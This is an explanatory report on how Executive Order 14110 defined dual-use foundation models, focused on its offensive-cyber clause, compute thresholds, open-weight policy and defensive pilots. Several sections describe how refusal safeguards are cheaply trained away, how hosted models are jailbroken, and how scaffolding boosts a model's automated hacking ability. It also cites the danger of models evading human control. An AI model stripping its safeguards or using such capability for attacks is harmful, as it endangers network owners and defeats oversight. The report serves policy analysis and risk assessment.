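# Offensive cyber capability in Executive Order 14110's definition of dual-use foundation models

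## The 2023 order and the ideas behind it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and trustworthy, on October 30, 2023. It was the centerpiece of US federal AI policy until President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covers hiring, housing and health care as well as national security. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. It listed three dangers: powerful offensive cyber operations, evasion of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The cyber clause, section 3(k)(ii), concerned operations in which a model finds and exploits security flaws automatically.

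Companies that built such models, or intended to, had to report to the Commerce Department. Yet in October 2023 nobody had a settled way to measure the cyber capability the order described, and as far as anyone could tell, no model quite fit the definition yet. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the order that week in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). He called all three dangers "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of them in the best models of the day.

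### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to executive departments and agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but courts accept that presidents may. *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress (Richards, 2021), explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated.

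The leading case is from 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under that test, a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wanted.

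Biden could give orders to the Secretary of Commerce, who works for the president, but he could not make the same kind of demand of OpenAI or Google unless a statute already allowed it. Section 4 of the order, on AI safety and security, therefore consists largely of instructions to cabinet secretaries. Biden imposed even the reporting duty this way, by telling the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports "in accordance with the Defense Production Act", a 1950 statute on industrial production for national defense.

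A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. In April 2024, well before the AI order was revoked, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, warned that it "could be overturned by a new president" and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

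### Models, flaws and attacks

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data, such as text and code from across the internet, and adaptable to many tasks. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, was the usual example. A system that can only compose music or forecast the weather is not a foundation model.

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Section 3(u) of the order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. Scharre put the cost of training a foundation model at tens of millions of dollars and the cost of modifying one afterward at a few hundred. Developers often train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a few hundred dollars of extra training can remove those refusals. This is why the definition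 covered models that someone could "easily" modify and applied even when the developer had added safeguards.

The other terms come from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow.

A cinema might sell tickets on a website whose programmer forgot to make the order form reject negative numbers. That missing check is a vulnerability, and it may do no harm for years. Then someone discovers that ordering minus two tickets makes the site pay the customer instead of charging them. The steps for doing this (entering minus two, choosing a refund to a card, and confirming) are an exploit. An attack happens only when someone follows those steps on the real site and takes the money. If the company that wrote the ticketing software doesn't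 yet know about the flaw, security specialists call it a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to prepare a fix. After the company issues a fix, called a patch, any cinema that hasn't installed it is still at risk.

In this example, a person noticed the flaw and worked out the recipe. A model that automated this work would read the ticketing software, spot the missing check, and write and test the recipe with little human help, then go on to the next program. A cinema's security staff would want the same ability, since they must find the flaw before they can fix it.

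AI red-teaming is the testing that might reveal whether a model can do this. Section 3(d) of the order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers adopt an adversary's methods, often working with the developer in a controlled environment. The word "vulnerabilities" has a wider meaning here than in the cyber clause, which concerned weaknesses that the model could find in other people's software. Here it means weaknesses in the AI system itself, including harmful outputs, unexpected behavior and openings for misuse. A cyber red-team test involves both meanings, because the flaw testers look for in the model is its ability to break into other systems.

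### The agencies

Most of the relevant work fell to the Commerce Department. The department assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of sensitive technology and surveys companies about the defense industrial base, to collect the reports on AI models. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes measurement standards and technical guidance. NIST is not a regulator, and companies mostly follow its guidance by choice. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for AI red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples.

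The Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST the same week Biden signed the order. In June 2025, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Under the 2023 order, the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions for reporting after consulting the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, and others. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the central decision about AI models' cyber capabilities to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

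### Where the cyber wording came from

By the summer of 2023, the language of the cyber clause had already appeared in research papers and in promises the White House had obtained from AI companies.

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for a list of dangerous capabilities, the first of which was "cyber-offense". In early July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went further and argued for government rules on frontier AI, its term for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Seven people signed both papers, and the authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the July paper as the main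 existing proposal of its kind.

Seven companies signed voluntary commitments on July 21. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment in the text they agreed to, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is red-teaming, and the text includes cyber capabilities among the subjects that deserve "significant attention". All four documents describe the cyber danger in nearly the same words.

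| Date in 2023 | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | "discover vulnerabilities in systems"; "write code for exploiting those vulnerabilities" |
| July 6 | Anderljung and colleagues | "automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| July 21 | Voluntary commitments, White House | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
| October 30 | The 2023 order, Federal Register | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |

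The July paper is the closest match to the order, and not only in the cyber phrase. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: weapons design by non-experts, personalized disinformation, offensive cyber capabilities, and evasion of human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". Section 3(k) omits disinformation but lists the other three in the same order, and its last item ends "through means of deception or obfuscation". That shared wording is much less likely to be a coincidence than a phrase like "vulnerability discovery", which is ordinary security jargon that two drafters could choose independently.

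The order's interim list of tests seems to have drawn on the voluntary commitments companies had already made, whereas its definition seems to have drawn on the research proposal. Until NIST issued its guidance, companies had to report any red-team results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software or tools to influence events, and self-replication. The commitments list biological and related weapons, cyber capabilities, tool use and self-replication in the same sequence, then add societal risks such as bias. Both links are inferences from the wording, since no public drafting record confirms them.

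There is some evidence about who drafted the order. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president demanding an account of its part in the order. His letter is partisan and presents the order as a censorship scheme. But it cites Politico reporting that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, whereas a RAND spokesperson described only initial recommendations for some provisions. The definition is in section 3, and neither account establishes who wrote the cyber clause.

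The documents shared vocabulary but differed in scope. Under the commitments, companies were to examine the ways a system could "aid" an attacker, which includes merely helping a skilled person work faster. The order's cyber clause set a higher bar by requiring a model capable of "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations". The order's drafters named only the finding and exploiting of flaws, while Shevlane and colleagues had a broader conception of cyber-offense. Theirs also included a model's ability to make good decisions once inside a network, avoid detection, and plant subtle bugs when people use it as a coding assistant.

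The order's cyber clause also omitted a caveat from the commitments, which note that such capabilities have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that automated discovery of flaws could end up helping defenders more than attackers, provided defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. The order dealt with defense separately, in section 4.3(b), which told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. A model good enough for those projects might well have met the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

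The larger difference was legal, because the commitments depended on the companies' good faith. They applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. On the day they were announced, Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues took effect.

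Anderljung and colleagues had argued that regulation needed safety standards, reports that show the government what developers are building, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licenses. Biden's order partly followed this approach by directing NIST to develop guidelines and making reporting compulsory. It contained no licensing scheme, and Scharre pointed out that it left open what would happen if officials judged a company's safety measures inadequate.

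The main events run from the first voluntary commitments to the 2026 order:

- July 21, 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including red-teaming for cyber capabilities.
- September 12, 2023: Eight more companies join them, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
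- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- July 26, 2024: AISI publishes its first draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models.
- September 11, 2024: BIS proposes a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes the order.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames AISI as CAISI.
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government testing of AI models' cyber capabilities.

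## What the cyber clause covered

The definition in section 3(k) has two sentences. The first lists features of the model, a level of ability, and three examples of the harm that ability could do. The word "and" joins the features to the ability, so a model needed all of them to meet the definition. The second sentence established that safeguards did not exempt a model. NIST's online glossary still has this wording in its entry for *dual-use foundation model*.

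### The general elements

A covered model had to be "trained on broad data", meaning material from many fields rather than one specialized collection. It also had to be a model that "generally uses self-supervision", a training method in which the correct answers come from the data itself. The developer hides the next word of a text, the model predicts it, and software adjusts the weights to make a correct prediction more likely next time. Because nobody has to label the examples by hand, developers can train on much of the internet. The word "generally" allowed for later training stages that rely on human labels or ratings.

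The definition required a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters", which in practice means weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, interpreted this as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A stricter reading of "tens" would require at least 20 billion, and the order gives no exact minimum.

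The model also had to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", which a large image generator would probably not be. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues on NIST's draft guidance, suggested naming image-only models as an exclusion. It also raised the concern that a specialized tool for designing biological molecules could be dangerous without being a foundation model. The order partly dealt with that by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on code.

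These features alone describe many models. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with self-supervised training and tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrow models. To separate the dangerous models from the rest, the definition relied on its last element, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

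*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes this element as "a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold". The task must pose a serious risk, and the model must perform it at a high level. Translating a cinema's website into French doesn't meet the risk threshold, however well a model does it. Breaking into a power company's control system does, but a model that repeatedly fails at it doesn't meet the capability threshold. The order set no scale for measuring either one. According to the paper, a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but cannot determine objectively whether its performance is "high", and usually cannot measure performance at all until the model exists. For reporting, the order instead used a placeholder of 10^26 training operations.

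Schuett and colleagues thought that few models, if any, posed serious risks at the time, but that cautious companies might treat their own models as covered anyway. Even so, they wanted NIST to leave some ambiguity in the definition, because nobody yet knew which models were dangerous.

### The cyber clause word by word

The cyber clause covered models "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide ...". Section 3 has 33 lettered paragraphs of definitions in the Federal Register text, but none defines a cyber operation, a vulnerability or "powerful", so readers had to rely on ordinary meanings and the surrounding text.

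"Powerful" describes the operations and could be measured by the damage done, the strength of the defenses overcome, or the number of victims hit at once. The definition's main sentence sets a minimum. The task had to pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, so emptying one cinema's bank account would not qualify.

The word "enabling" widened the clause, because a model could qualify through what people were able to do with it, even if it never launched an attack by itself. "Automated" narrowed the clause. A model that points out a suspicious line of code and leaves everything else to a human analyst is providing assistance, which is hardly automation. It is less clear how much human direction the clause allowed. Section 4.7, on the release of government data, refers to "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", while section 3(k) uses the weaker word "automated".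 A model that carried out the steps while a person picked the targets could therefore probably qualify.

Because the clause joined "discovery" and "exploitation" with "and", it required both abilities. If a cinema's ticketing site accepts orders for a negative number of tickets, noticing this is discovery, and using it to collect a refund is exploitation. "Discovery" could mean finding a flaw that nobody knew about, or finding that a particular network still has a well-known flaw because its owner never installed the patch. The second is much easier and may be all an attacker needs. The order does not make clear which meaning its drafters intended.

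The phrase "wide range of potential targets" excluded a model that could break into only one brand of office printer. It is less clear whether the phrase covered a model that could exploit only a single flaw in software used by millions of organizations. The range is very wide if it is measured by the number of victims, but not if it is measured by the variety of systems the model can defeat. Measuring by variety fits better with a definition of general-purpose models, although measuring by victims tracks the harm more closely.

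### Three examples, and two different tests

The words "such as by" introduce the three listed dangers as examples, not a complete list. A model that was exceptionally good at manipulating financial markets might have met the definition by posing a serious risk to national economic security, even if it posed no danger involving weapons, hacking or human control. A model outside the cyber clause could therefore still fall under section 3(k), although anyone relying on an unlisted danger would have had to show that it was comparably serious.

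The cyber clause covers operations the model makes possible, whoever runs them, while the weapons clause is limited to help for non-experts. The weapons clause covers a model that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more accessible by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". To apply it, an evaluator has to compare non-experts' chances of success with and without the model. The cyber clause requires no such comparison. A model useful only to a government's best hackers could therefore meet the cyber clause, but one useful only to experienced weapons chemists would not meet the weapons clause.

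There is a reasonable case for treating the two dangers differently. Non-experts have long been able to get hacking tools. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report, noted that tools and exploits had for years been getting easier for poorly resourced attackers to obtain, and that Metasploit, a well-known attack toolkit, is free online. Weapons still require materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. OpenAI later drew a similar line in its safety framework, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explained. The company's example of a "High" capability in biology is meaningful help to novices. In cybersecurity, it expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and operate on a larger scale.

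The cyber clause sets no baseline for comparison, so it gives no guidance on a model that only does what free tools already do. NIST's later drafts addressed this problem under the term "marginal risk."

### "Easily modified", with or without safeguards

A model met the definition if it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance. The closing sentence added that models qualify even if developers provide them with "technical safeguards that attempt to prevent users" from exploiting the unsafe abilities. Together these provisions rest on an argument with four steps:

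1. Safeguards such as refusal training change what a model will do on request, but leave most of what it can do intact.
2. People can remove or get around those safeguards cheaply.
3. Anyone who does so gains the use of whatever ability lay underneath.
4. A government that wants to know which models are dangerous should therefore look at the underlying ability and disregard the safeguards.

Good evidence supports the claim about underlying ability. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained one of the company's models to comply with unsafe requests, its refusals fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities. Removing safety training is also cheap, at least for anyone who has the weights. NTIA cites research in which researchers removed it from a version of Llama 2, a Meta model, for less than $200.

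The argument is weaker for models that customers can reach only through the developer's own service. People do jailbreak these models, or trick them into giving forbidden answers, but the developer can monitor requests, block some of them, close accounts and improve the safeguards later. None of this counted under the safeguards sentence. One defense of the sentence is that a thief who copies the weights escapes the developer's monitoring, and the order separately required companies to report how they protected their weights. The risk of theft makes a closed model worth knowing about, but it does not make the model as dangerous as one that anyone can download.

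"Easily" is also vague. A $200 job is clearly easy, but it is unclear whether the word covers changes made by the adversary Wallace and colleagues assumed, who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time. California's legislature tried to be more exact in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the bill's final version treated a modified copy of a covered model as a covered model itself if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That provision had a different purpose, deciding when a modified copy needed its own regulation, but it shows that lawmakers could have put numbers on modification.

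Critics argued that a definition like this covers almost everything, because nearly any capable general-purpose model writes code, and a model that writes good code may need only a little more training to write exploits. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on a draft that used the order's term, argued more broadly that virtually any technological tool has both harmless and harmful uses, so "dual-use" is nearly meaningless as a basis for regulation. It also argued that the definition implied a presumption of harm.

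The complaint about the label "dual-use" is fair, but the label had little effect on which models section 3(k) covered. Besides being useful for both good and ill, a model had to reach a high level at a seriously dangerous task after an easy modification. The complaint about "easily modified" is harder to answer, because nobody could predict how much a little extra training would improve a given model's abilities. How much this matters depends largely on the consequences of being covered. Under the 2023 order, developers had to report to the government, and a few unnecessary reports are acceptable if they help avoid missing a dangerous model. The same wording would be a poor basis for a licensing scheme, in which a mistake could keep a harmless model off the market.

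### Open weights and the NTIA report

The argument about safeguards applies most directly to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Section 4.6 of the order described both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards". Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report with recommendations, but did not restrict such models in the order. NTIA, which handled the work, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report that July.

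Releasing weights is hard to undo. NTIA gave the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A website can delete its copy, but people who already have the weights can go on sharing them. They can also run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they are doing. This privacy is a major attraction for a hospital with confidential records, but it also suits an attacker.

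NTIA called Mixtral a dual-use foundation model even though nobody had shown that it could do anything as dangerous as section 3(k) described. The agency used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while conceding that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities. It seems to have sorted models by size and openness and left the question of danger for later. That was sensible for a policy report, since a strict reading of the definition might have left it with no models to discuss. But it means the report is not evidence that any open model met the cyber clause.

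NTIA concluded that the added cyber risk from open weights "remains unclear" and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. Training a model further on hacking tasks could help most when attackers work regularly enough to have plenty of data and somewhere to practice, though hackers whose methods already work might not bother. The agency thought the largest near-term boost might be to phishing and similar deceptions. It also saw benefits for defenders. A company can adapt an open model to its own network without sending sensitive data to an outside firm, and security teams can use open models to imitate the attackers they expect to face.

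NTIA concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It said the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for the time being, and should instead collect and evaluate evidence and stay ready to act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* quoted the passage advising against restrictions with approval.

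Waiting for evidence is risky because, as NTIA acknowledged, proof of a danger might appear only after developers had built or released the models that pose it. Nobody can recall a released model. NTIA's most useful recommendation was therefore a less prominent one, that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights and make the results public as far as possible.

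### Hard cases

The Commerce Department never published a ruling on whether a particular model met the cyber clause, so the best way to work out what the clause covered is to apply it to examples. Several of the systems below appeared after Trump revoked the order and are included only to test the wording.

A conventional fuzzing tool is clearly outside section 3(k), because it is not an AI model trained on broad data. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash, since a crash often points to a flaw. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, automates the discovery of flaws in many kinds of software. The drafters were regulating a class of technology, so the definition did not cover tools outside that class, however dangerous they were.

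Small specialized models are harder to cover. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with seven billion parameters that reads code in Python, C, C++ or Java and reasons about whether it contains a flaw. With supporting software to gather the relevant code, the model did better than AFL++ on five real projects. It also found 15 zero-days in the current versions of five popular projects. Yet it is too small to meet section 3(k)'s definition, and probably too narrow. The researchers trained it on reasoning from two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, after discarding the wrong answers. If large models can pass dangerous skills to small ones like this, a minimum size will exclude some dangerous models.

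VulnLLM-R also does not meet the exploitation half of the clause, because its makers built it only to detect flaws. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same limitation would still fall outside the words "discovery and exploitation", but its developer should not have relied on that for long. If modest extra training would teach the model to write working exploits, it "could be easily modified" to meet the clause. And if it produced a long list of unpatched flaws in hospital equipment, the words "such as by" left room to argue that this posed a serious risk in its own right.

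Phishing falls outside the clause for a different reason. A convincing email from a fake bank exploits the reader's trust and doesn't require a flaw in any software. A model that could write only such emails would probably also fail the requirement of wide applicability. A general-purpose model that was very good at them might be covered under "such as by", but only if the fraud reached a scale that threatened national security or the economy. Section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, used broader language. It concerned models with capabilities that "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", which easily includes phishing. The cyber clause, by contrast, left out the use of AI that NTIA, nine months later, thought might help attackers most in the near term. That was defensible in a definition aimed at extreme dangers, but it makes the clause an incomplete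 summary of AI's cyber risks.

An open-weight model that refuses harmful requests is still judged by how capable it becomes once someone removes the refusals. OpenAI ran a similar test on the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, before releasing the weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained the model further in cybersecurity, as a well-funded attacker might. It still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for cyber risk. The modified model was therefore also below OpenAI's threshold. The government might have set a different standard, but the method is the right one for section 3(k), and the result is evidence against the claim that "easily modified" covers every capable model.

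The hardest case is a modest model that becomes strong because of the software around it. Developers call this software scaffolding. It lets a model run programs, see the results, keep notes and try again. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters and studied five ways in which an attacker could improve it without outside help. The attacker could:

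- let the model attempt the same task repeatedly
- allow more steps in each attempt
- have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- retrain it on its own successes
- have it redesign the scaffolding

Such methods raised its success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 percent relative to its starting rate, using about eight hours on one high-end chip.

Only the retraining changes the model's weights, so the other four methods don't count if "modified" in section 3(k) means a change to the model itself. The order's definitions give this reading some support. Section 3(k) uses the term "AI model", which the order defines as "a component of an information system", rather than the much broader "AI system", which it defines separately. But a model can exhibit its abilities only through software, so it would be odd to test it with the worst available scaffolding and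 call the result its performance. A reading that counts the other four methods seems to suit the clause's purpose better, since an attacker doesn't care which component provides the capability.

The experiment is limited evidence. Its puzzles came from a competition for high school students and were far easier than a "powerful" operation. Repeated attempts also work best on a private copy of the target. Wei and colleagues stressed that a live network may lock the account or raise an alarm after a few failures. Wallace and colleagues briefly tried scaffolding on gpt-oss and found that it made little difference to the model's cyber performance. Still, the general problem remains. Section 3(k) mentions neither scaffolding nor the computing power used to run AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the abilities and risks of these systems increasingly come from both, which makes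 models a poor target for rules.

### The same ability used for defense

The defensive pilots in section 4.3(b) were meant for "the discovery and remediation of vulnerabilities", while the cyber clause refers to "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Both start with finding a flaw, and whether the work is defensive or offensive depends only on whether someone then fixes or exploits it.

The Defense Department was to run a pilot on national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security was to run one on the rest of the government's systems. Each had 180 days to complete its pilot and 270 days to report the results, including any flaws it had found and fixed. Both had reported by July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

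Homeland Security gave its pilot to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA compared vulnerability detection software that used AI, including large language models, with software that did not. It tested the products in a controlled environment and during security assessments of federal partners' networks, and included only products available by the end of 2023. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* reports that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools, not a replacement. In some cases analysts needed considerable time to learn the new products for an improvement that "may be negligible", and some tools behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to diagnose. CISA's public fact sheet doesn't give the number of flaws found or fixed, so outsiders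 cannot judge how large the differences were.

For the Defense Department, US Cyber Command chose Panoptic Junction, a tool the Army was already developing through the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order* reports that the tool grew out of guidance from early 2023, months before the order. It combines a computer system's security records with intelligence about current threats to identify the most important dangers to that system. A second set of AI functions then searches the system's activity logs for signs of an intruder. The Army was especially interested in attackers who avoid detection by using a network's own legitimate tools, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had done in American infrastructure.

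This work is useful, but it is mostly a search for intruders, whereas the order had called for a search for vulnerabilities. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that the prototype detected malicious activity with 87 percent success. In DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who led Army Cyber Command, said that any attacks it missed were either unsuccessful or arguably harmless. Neither the figure nor her comment includes the rate of false alarms, and reducing them was one of the goals of the year-long trial that followed. The result also has little bearing on the cyber clause, because spotting an intruder in a log is a different skill from finding a flaw in a program.

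CISA's pilot was the closer test of that skill, and its findings dated quickly. In early 2024, the agency's analysts wondered whether AI tools were worth the time it took to learn them. Two years later, the agency was advising organizations on how to handle the flaws these tools were finding. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI was finding flaws at unprecedented speed and volume, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The 2026 order also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws "at scale", with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

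## Computing power as a stand-in for cyber capability

Nobody had to show that a model could hack before the reporting duty applied to it. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define "technical conditions", the measurable criteria that would decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report. Until the Secretary did so, the order relied on amounts of arithmetic. Its text in the Federal Register covered:

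- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations
- any model whose training took more than 10^23 operations, if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences
- any cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, or operations, used to train it. Multiplying two numbers is one operation. The order counted both whole-number and floating-point (roughly, decimal) operations, so a developer could not fall below the threshold by switching from one to the other.

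Under the order's computing thresholds, a company had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations even if it could not find a simple software flaw, but not a model trained with 10^25 operations that could break into power stations. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed keeping the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, while raising the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

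### Working out the numbers

A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two go into making a prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the weights.

A model with 500 billion parameters therefore needs 6 × 500 billion, or 3 trillion, operations for every token, so it would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. By the same formula, that corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

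Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its larger model, V4-Pro, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The order counted operations performed, so the formula should use 49 billion. V4-Pro would then reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 340 trillion tokens, more than 20 times the estimate for Llama 3.1. Using the total of 1.6 trillion would lower that figure to about 10 trillion tokens, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded the threshold.

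The cluster threshold follows from the model threshold. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent utilization, the same cluster would take about 29 days. The threshold thus covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A company could split its chips between two data centers to keep each below 10^20, but the computation used to train a model across both would still count toward the model threshold.

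A computing cluster at the order's threshold would be hard to overlook. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the speed of one Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, as 312 trillion operations per second. The cluster would need about 320,000 A100s, or roughly 100,000 of the newer H100s. Data centers have since grown well past that size. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

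### Why biology got a lower line

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Specialized biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. Even so, Heim and Koessler were unsure that a biological threshold made sense. They proposed two tests for any threshold in a specialized field: whether more compute reliably makes models in that field more dangerous, and whether the number of developers covered would be manageable. They found little research on whether more compute makes biological models more dangerous, and they worried that too many developers could afford to train models above the threshold.

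The order set no equivalent threshold for cyber, and a code threshold would have had problems by the same tests. A seven-billion-parameter model, the size of the flaw-finding VulnLLM-R, reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much computing costs around $70,000, which a university department could afford. A limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on code would have covered many ordinary programming assistants. It would also have missed general-purpose models, which learn to program from data that is only partly code. Biological sequences are easier to separate from other data. Still, a small model built specifically for hacking had no threshold of its own, although the order named cyber operations as one of its three main dangers.

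### Four kinds of model

A model's cyber ability can be higher or lower than its training compute suggests. In the table below, "strong" means able to write working exploits for real software with little help. The cyber clause may have required more than this.

| | Strong at cyber tasks | Weak at cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^26** | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) |
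| **Below 10^26** | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, 2026) | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) |

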